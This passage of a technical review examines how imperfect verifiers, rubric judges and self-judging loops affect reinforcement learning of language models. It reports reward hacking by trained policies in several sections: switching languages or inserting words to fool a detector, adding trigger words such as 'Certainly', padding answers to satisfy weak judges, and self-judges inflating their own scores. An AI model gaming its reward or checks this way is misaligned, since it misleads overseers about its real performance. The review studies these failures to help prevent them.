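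To estimate a and b, the developer needs answers already known to be right or wrong, so the regress returns in a smaller form. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,494 GSM8K problems, kept half of the reference answers, and changed numbers in the other half to make them wrong. With 747 wrong answers, the sampling error on a rate near 10% is about two percentage points. The larger doubt is whether the verifier's error rate on these altered answers matches its error rate on a policy's real mistakes.

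The rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without access to references, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A developer who relies on the correction would need fresh labelled answers from time to time, but only enough to update the two rates.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula assumes that errors fall at random among the right answers and among the wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 breaks this assumption, and a policy can learn to exploit such a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both kinds in a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Without these errors, training raised two small models from about 20% to 90% correct.

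Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. In that case, one model switched to Chinese, and the other kept using English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector.

Patterned false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every wrong answer was earning full reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy began writing code-like text with an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the clean verifier.

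The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right value. This lowered the initial error rate but produced a worse policy, probably because the reward now pushed it towards consistent over- or underestimates. Substituting a perfect verifier at every tenth step rescued the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

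Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The policy cannot do this with every false positive. In one study they cite, weak coding tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged, and the wrongly rewarded answers did not become more common over 800 steps.

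This distinction explains some of the apparent conflict in the literature, but even random errors may do lasting harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates, a and b, in code training, and the best test score stayed between 0.84 and 0.91 unless a was 50% and b was at least 40%. This supports the title less than it seems to, because the sweep used a single random seed and much of the score did not depend on the verifier's verdicts. The policy still reached 0.78 when both rates were 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that sampling many more answers per problem did not recover the accuracy lost to random errors.

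A rising benchmark score is also weak evidence that a verifier works. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark problems. The result matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

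### Training on refutations alone

Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong solutions, the opposite of the usual error in programs that match answers. A failed test usually reveals a bug, while a pass means only that these tests found none. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

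*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Each problem in CodeContests, a programming dataset, came with about two public tests, compared with 12 in the full suite. Of the programs by a 4-billion-parameter model that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong in CodeContests and 65% in TACO, another programming dataset. Ordinary GRPO would reward these wrong programs too.

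Their method, negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), learns only from the failures. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem, and the algorithm lowers the probability of those that fail. Each reduction is weighted by 2σ(βΔ), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, β is 0.1, and Δ is the log of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original policy. The weight is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and approaches zero as the answer becomes less likely, so the algorithm does not keep pushing down answers that are already unlikely.

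The algorithm then multiplies the push against each failed answer by the share of the 16 answers that passed. It never directly rewards the passing answers. If four passed, each failure receives a quarter of the full push. If none passed, the policy doesn't change, because punishing all 16 answers wouldn't show it what to write instead.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter policy solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts after NOPO, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. Those runs trained and tested on the same problems, but NOPO also did better on unseen ones. After training on CodeContests, the NOPO policy averaged 29.5% on three other coding benchmarks, while the GRPO policy averaged 23.3%, slightly below the untrained model. Among CodeContests programs that passed the public tests, the share that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% under NOPO and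 rose under GRPO. In the repair regress, further training usually makes a verifier less reliable, but on this task NOPO made the public tests more reliable.

The method needs refutations that are both common and correct. On olympiad maths problems, the policy's own base model searched for errors but flagged only 9 to 13% of the wrong answers, and NOPO's results were within a point of GRPO's. Tests can also be wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

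NOPO's advantage also disappears when the policy has only one attempt. On CodeContests, the policy then solved 26.9% of problems after NOPO, 37.2% after GRPO and 25.0% before training. With 512 attempts, it solved 67.0% after NOPO and 48.5% after GRPO, but this counts a problem as solved if any of the 512 programs is right. Someone still has to find the right program, and the public tests are unreliable for this because wrong programs also pass them.

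## Written scoring criteria applied by a language model

Many requests have no reference answer that a program could compare a response with. A good reply to a patient with chest pain needs accurate facts, the right warnings and a suitable tone, and two good replies may have almost no sentences in common. For such tasks, developers can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the fraction of criteria it meets becomes the reward.

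### From a checklist to a reward

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, give the example of a prompt with three requirements: the answer must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that has three bullet points and mentions Paris but uses the word "travel" meets two of the three requirements and earns 2/3. An all-or-nothing reward would give it 0, the same as an answer that met none of the requirements.

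A plain average treats every criterion as equally important. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead give each criterion j a weight wⱼ and let cⱼ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If the three bullet points are essential, Paris is important and "travel" is a pitfall, the answer above scores 1.7/2.6, or 0.65. An answer that has the three bullet points and avoids "travel" but never mentions Paris scores 1.9/2.6, or 0.73. Someone has to decide whether the second answer should rank higher, and even perfect marking of each criterion would not reveal a mistake in the weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a way to infer the weights from up to eight of a person's comparisons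 between answers, but the resulting scores still need a separate audit.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better overall, but a single score doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

Language models wrote most of their rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. To evaluate this approach, the researchers trained policies on part of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested them on the rest. The policy trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and the one trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9%. The score fell to 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, about the same as when the judge had a reference answer and no rubric (31.7%). Much of the human knowledge in these rubrics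 therefore seems to come from the reference answers.

### Errors in the criteria and errors in the marking

A rubric reward can be wrong because the criteria are poor or because the judge misapplies them. Dash and colleagues separated these two causes by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on instructions that a program could check, without using the program in training. They varied the source of the checklist and the judge, then tested each policy on IFEval, a benchmark of similar instructions.

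| Source of the checklist | Score with a 20-billion-parameter judge | Score with a 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements, from the dataset | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The untrained policy scored 73.9%, and a policy trained on the program's verdicts scored 87.2%. Better checklists and better judges both helped. Training brought no improvement when it used DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the untrained policy as judge.

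A judge can be more accurate when it scores each requirement separately. When the smaller judge gave one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 48% of the answers that met every requirement and 34% of those that did not. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that were not. At these rates, an answer that meets two of three requirements scores 0.68 on average, and one that meets all three scores 0.87. This gap of about 0.20 is larger than the 0.14 gap between complete and incomplete answers under the single verdict. Averaging the marks also reduces random noise, but not errors that recur across criteria.

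Partial credit has the drawback of rewarding incomplete answers. The advantage of checklists also depends on the judge. After 500 steps, training on checklists scored 84.2% with the smaller judge, compared with 80.8% for training on single verdicts, but with the larger judge it scored slightly lower, at 85.0% compared with 85.6%.

Dash and colleagues also use one model as both policy and judge, which removes the need for a separate judge. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Because both roles used the same parameters, training could raise the reward by making the judge output "yes" more often. Several safeguards together prevented the collapse and raised the score to 77.0%. One was a supply of examples with known correct marks, so the system still relied on outside judgements.

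### Criteria that shift during grading

Even a careful person may be unable to write the right criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. The participants had to check a model's lists of well-known people and things named in 100 tweets.

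The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they could discover those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe two forms. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants at first rejected any list containing an entry that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. Another said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" about whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag.

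Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. Nine people working on one small task for up to 40 minutes are weak evidence for such a general claim. Still, the finding is a problem for reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers. The two forms of drift also call for different responses. A newly noticed fault is a good reason to extend a rubric, but someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may have understood the task better or may have lowered the standard to suit the model.

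Later work tries to keep the criteria up to date during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria throughout training by comparing pairs of answers. Some of these criteria target attempts to game the rubric, such as listing far more items than the question needs. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, because a fixed rubric stops distinguishing between answers once most of them meet it. Both methods rely on a model to find new faults. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) draws on experts by revising the rubric until a model using it can predict the comments they wrote on a text.

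A criterion's effect can also change while its wording stays the same, as the policy learns to meet the literal wording without serving its purpose. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the scores with those of a fixed strong judge or with held-out human annotations, and calling for new rubrics or a human audit when the correlation drops.

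### A policy that learned to satisfy a weak judge

The most detailed evidence on marking comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with a weak judge marking its answers against rubrics in some runs and a strong judge in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), not used in training, marked the same answers against the same criteria.

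To choose the judges, the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy. During training, they tested the policy every 25 steps and examined newly credited criteria, which the judge had rejected at the previous test but now accepted. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
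|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score (medical run) | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| Final HealthBench score (medical run) | 0.277 | 0.316 |

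Under the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in wrong credits.

That rise alone does not show that the policy was learning new ways to exploit the judge. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few new correct credits, but a noisy judge will keep accepting some criteria it previously rejected, so the share of wrong credits would grow even without exploitation. The falling HealthBench score is stronger evidence of harm.

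Mahmoud and colleagues classified the causes of 53,447 errors in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both. A second judge of this kind may therefore miss many of the same errors, although this is less certain because models also did the classifying.

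### What supports the panel's verdicts

All these error rates depend on the panel being right. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the panel with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert marks in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for the "pass" and "fail" marks so that the more common mark does not dominate.

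The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is within the range reported for agreement between human experts. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the experts' marks support ranking it below the panel. The strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel members. The experts' marks therefore give little reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when they disagree.

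The experts also marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge. Huang and colleagues' check on GPT-4o had the same limitation. HealthBench offers some outside support because physicians wrote its rubrics, but in this study another model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with a different policy and a single stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. This is a good reason to trust the direction of the change more than the size of the gap. However, they acknowledge that the stronger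 judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes.

Some checks on the marking need no panel. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria while leaving the answers unchanged, so correct verdicts should also have reversed. The verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open models. Another model wrote the reversed criteria and people checked them only informally, so some of the failures may come from bad reversals. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in the judge so researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

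Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use the signal to decide when to stop training without running a panel, but the evidence that it works still comes from comparing it with the panel's scores.

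### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Even a perfect judge would not solve the problem if the rubric left out something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

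A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The policy's answers became 2.8 times as long during this run, and they contained more false claims.

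The comparison without rubrics also used written criteria. The researchers instructed the models to score five qualities, including conciseness, and to count false claims. These instructions were in effect a second, more general rubric that penalised what the first one left out. The HealthBench score rose during the same run. People would need to compare the answers directly to decide which result better reflects the quality of the answers.

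### One targeted check in place of many

Marking every criterion takes a lot of work, and for some tasks nobody can list them all. A program, for instance, may fail on any of countless inputs. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the critic, to read each of the policy's answers and propose the criterion that the answer is most likely to fail. An outside validator then checks only that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

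The method relies on the fact that an answer meets all its criteria exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If R is 1 when answer y to prompt x meets criterion c and 0 otherwise, training looks for

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

where the critic chooses c after reading y. With a perfect critic, one check would be as good as checking everything. With a real critic, a pass shows only that the proposed criterion was met.

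Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, with a validator that compared facts with Wikipedia. Training took about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact, and the trained policy's facts were 88.9% accurate, compared with 86.7% for that method. The saving depends on how well the critic picks out facts that are likely to be wrong. After training, an eight-sentence biography contained about 27 checkable facts, of which three were wrong, so checking one at random would find an error only 11% of the time.

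In coding, the method ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for ordinary training on test results, and its policy scored slightly higher on average. Much of this 41-fold reduction in tests probably came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

The critic has to keep learning too. When the researchers froze it in the biography task, the policy learned to write fewer facts, and the number of correct ones fell below the untrained policy's.

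The critic is rewarded for finding faults, so without a validator to check its claims, it could earn full reward by inventing faults, as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier could. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a smaller policy's accuracy after training was 60.7%, compared with 61.9% before training and 81.7% with the real validator. The method therefore reduces the number of outside checks but depends on each one being reliable. Wikipedia can be used to check biographies, and executable tests can check code. For medical advice or a poem, the validator might have to be another judge.

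### Repairing rubrics automatically

Rubrics that models write without help can be very poor. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that people picked the better of two answers 92% of the time when they followed human-written rubrics, but 61% of the time when they followed rubrics written by Gemini. With the same switch, Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54%, close to guessing. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written medical rubrics miss the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones, and that it helps to show the model existing rubrics for similar questions.

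Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer designed to get full marks. In their example, the rubric checks only the name of France's capital, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. If the answer gets full marks and a quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric to catch the defect. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

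The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Rubrics written in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out the bad answers. Its rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons of trained policies, though the judge was itself a language model, GPT-4.1.

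RubricArmor needs no human labels while it revises a rubric, but the result depends on the quality judge. In the main tests, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the rubric, attacked it, confirmed the defects and made the repairs. A factual error that this model does not recognise would remain after every round, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. Liang and colleagues instead rank rubrics by their effect on revised answers.

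*Rubric Dropout* makes a rubric harder to exploit without changing it, by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Every answer to a prompt is scored on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Ignoring half of the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. But the policy still got worse with further training. In science, its score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

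## A model that judges its own judgements: Meta-Rewarding

Adding a stronger judge or repairing a rubric still leaves a model at the top whose verdicts nobody has checked. Meta-Rewarding, a training method from 2024, tries to do without a separate top level by having one language model check itself in a loop. The model writes answers, scores them, and then acts as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgements to decide which were better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model could improve at both answering and judging without further human labels. Their models are now old, but the paper is still the clearest early test of this approach because it tracked the judge and the meta-judge as well as the answers.

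### Self-Rewarding and why it stalled

Meta-Rewarding grew out of an earlier loop with two roles instead of three. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers usually freeze a reward model once they have fitted it to human preferences, so it cannot improve along with the policy. They used one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, both to write answers and to score them. In each round it wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO, and the newly trained model wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

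The researchers used human judgements to train the model before the first round of self-training. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people also ranked the answers. To teach it to judge, they had it write evaluations of ranked answers and kept only those whose scores matched the human ranking. Training on the 1,630 resulting examples raised the judge's agreement with held-out human rankings by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then added 3 points in total, raising agreement to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

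The answers improved more clearly. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds. However, the average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues themselves also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. Maths and logical reasoning hardly improved. The researchers trained only three successive models and expected the gains to level off.

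Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they ran the method for four rounds on a smaller model, with a correction for length. The fourth round added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the score on Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts, fell from 28.2% to 27.3%. Their explanation is that the training rewards better answers but does not directly reward better judging.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, offer a different explanation, which doesn't require any fault in the judge. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too, and over four rounds the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. The DPO update is proportional to

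$$\nabla \log \pi(\text{chosen}) - \nabla \log \pi(\text{rejected})$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, so the update fades as the two answers become alike. The researchers restored the contrast by taking rejected answers from the initial model when those scored lower, and some of the chosen ones from a briefly trained future version. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7% with ordinary Self-Rewarding. This keeps the training signal alive, but the model still decides for itself which answers are good.

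### One model in three roles

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. Each round used 5,000 prompts written by another model. The policy, which they call the actor, wrote seven answers to each prompt, and the same model then judged each answer 11 times, for a total of about 385,000 judgements a round. An answer's reward was the average of its valid scores.

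The judge favoured long answers, so the chosen answer was the shortest of those scoring close enough to the top to count as equally good. A setting called ρ defined this band of scores. If the best answer scores 4.8, the worst scores 3.8 and ρ is 0.4, the band runs from 4.4 to 4.8. The rejected answer was the longest one in a matching band at the bottom, which runs from 3.8 to 4.2 in this example.

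To train the judge, the researchers selected the answer for each prompt that had the most varied scores, since the judge was least certain about that answer. The 11 judgements of each selected answer form 55 pairs. The meta-judge, which is the same model with different instructions, read the prompt, the answer, the scoring criteria and two judgements, then picked the more accurate judgement. It compared every pair in both orders, so a single answer could require 110 comparisons.

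The researchers then corrected for any preference for the judgement shown first or second. If W₁ and W₂ are the total wins in the first and second positions, the weights for a win in each position are

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1+W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1+W_2}$$

If the judgement shown first wins 60 comparisons and the one shown second wins 40, a win in first position is weighted 0.4 and a win in second position 0.6, so each position gets a total credit of 24. A judgement that beats another in both orders earns 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If the meta-judge always picks whichever judgement comes first, each earns 0.4 and neither gains an advantage.

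These credits go into an Elo calculation, named after the rating system for chess players. It finds the ratings ε that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

where B_mn is the credit that judgement m earned against judgement n. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to judgements instead of answers. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings became a chosen and a rejected example, unless the chosen one was too long, because the meta-judge preferred wordy judgements. DPO then trained the model on the pairs of judgements together with the pairs of answers.

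Wu and colleagues say the process needs no extra human data beyond the initial judging examples. *SERL* (2025), a later self-training method that used Meta-Rewarding as a baseline, classes those examples as an external training signal. People also adjusted ρ between rounds and chose which checkpoint to keep. Meta-Rewarding therefore belongs with the systems that use human labels only at the start.

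### Better answers, with a less certain cause

The answers improved in every round on AlpacaEval 2. The table compares length-adjusted win rates for Meta-Rewarding and Wu and colleagues' version of Self-Rewarding, which has no meta-judge.

| | Original model | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, with meta-judge | 22.9% | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
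| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, without | 22.9% | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, with meta-judge | 55.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, without | 55.8% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings, with meta-judge | 62.8% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings, without | 62.8% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

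The rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large for an 8-billion-parameter model, but all except about four points of it also occurred without the meta-judge. Even those four points are hard to attribute to the meta-judge. Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding were only 0.6 points apart after round 3, and nearly all of the final gap appeared in round 4, when neither method was training its judge on meta-judgements. Their length settings also differed, with Self-Rewarding using ρ = 0 for three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth, while Meta-Rewarding moved from 0 to 0.32 and then 0.4. Raising ρ to 0.3 in the last round of Self-Rewarding increased its score only to 35.8%, so that round's setting explains little of the gap, but the researchers did not test the earlier settings.

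On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and Self-Rewarding at 27.3%, each give or take about two points. Self-Rewarding had been slightly ahead a round earlier. GPT-4 judged both tests.

Some evidence supports the loop, though. When the researchers replaced the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger external reward model, the first round reached 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspect that the external model favoured long answers.

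### The judge and meta-judge drift

After one round of training, the meta-judge had become far more biased. Given two judgements with different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When the scores were equal, it preferred the judgement shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%.

Position bias mostly wastes comparisons, because a meta-judge that picks the first judgement in both orders gives the two equal credit. Nothing in the procedure corrects for a preference for high scores. By the second round, the meta-judge picked the judgement with the higher score in 98% of comparisons. If the judge overrates an answer about as often as it underrates it, the higher score should be the more accurate one in only roughly half of them.

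The researchers then used DPO to train the judge to write the kind of judgement the meta-judge preferred. After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. They measured this on answers from the original model, so the whole rise came from the judge. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it had been told to use whole numbers. Wu and colleagues note that these fractions at least helped to separate good answers from one another.

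Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, then used only pairs of answers for training in the third and fourth. They report that position bias persisted despite their correction and hindered further improvement in round 3.

It is less clear whether the judge became more accurate. In one test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 compared the two. After the final round, the judge agreed with GPT-4 64.50% of the time when trained with the meta-judge and 64.44% without it. The meta-judge seemed to help more in the first two rounds, when agreement was about five and seven points higher with it, and the better preference pairs from those rounds may have helped the policy later. In a second test, GPT-4 chose the pairs, and final agreement was 57.4% with the meta-judge and 53.0% without it. That test had only 170 pairs, so each figure is uncertain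 by about seven points either way.

The model's agreement with human rankings fell in the first round, rose to 66.6% in the second and ended at 63.0%, almost the same as the original model's. The first version of the paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that the improvement "is not sustained" and suggests that the model's own answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. It also lists as a weakness the model's limited progress in judging answers it had not written. The version published in 2025 has the same figures but leaves out both remarks.

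Some of this drift could be detected without human labels. Swapping the order of two judgements exposes position bias, and a 98% preference for the higher score is suspicious in itself. But within the loop, the rising scores would have looked like progress. The researchers had to compare the judge with GPT-4 and with people to learn whether it ranked answers any better. The experiment also ended after four rounds, while the policy's answers were still improving, so it was too short to show how the drift would eventually affect the policy.

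### Would a better scoring scale help?

Wu and colleagues partly blame the five-point scale. It often produced ties, and as scores approached the maximum, further improvement became hard to detect. They suggest a more detailed scale covering several qualities, or direct comparisons between answers.

The choice of scale can matter a lot. When Yuan and colleagues tested the same model with two five-point scales, its rankings of pairs of answers matched people's 65.1% of the time with one scale and 26.6% with the other. A finer scale would also delay the point at which every good answer gets nearly full marks. But it would not stop a meta-judge from preferring the judgement with the higher score, which on a 100-point scale would push scores towards 100.

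Comparing answers directly is a better remedy for this bias because there is no score to inflate, but it leaves position bias in place. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, finds that judges favour the answer in the first position for every criterion and language tested. When judges compared the overall quality of each pair in both orders, they chose the first answer both times in 16% of comparisons and the second both times in 5%. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time. Several of the judges tested are small or fairly old, so the newest models may do better.

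Scoring answers one at a time doesn't avoid the problem either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that when judges score against a rubric, an irrelevant change in ordering can change which answer comes top. Even for the least biased judge in the study, this happened on 21 to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

### Later loops

In a more recent experiment, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a self-judging loop for longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes how they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems. After each solution, they asked the same model whether the answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge worked about as well as using the continually changing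 one, which suggests that a self-judging loop can work for a while when the judge starts out good enough.

With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with repeated answers and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four models of different families, which should be hard to exploit because a very low probability from one model sharply lowers the average. If three models give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is −1.16, lower than the −0.69 for an answer to which all four give 50%. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the models rated as correct. Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented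 the collapse.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, the January 2026 survey, compares four main works on meta-judges. One reports that larger and more varied pools of judges reduce position bias but do not always improve overall consistency. Another uses meta-judges to filter out unreliable judgements, with promising results on a set of only 350. None of the results the survey reports shows a self-trained meta-judge's biases shrinking from round to round. The survey calls the approach promising but concludes that stacking models has limited value, because they share biases and meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth".

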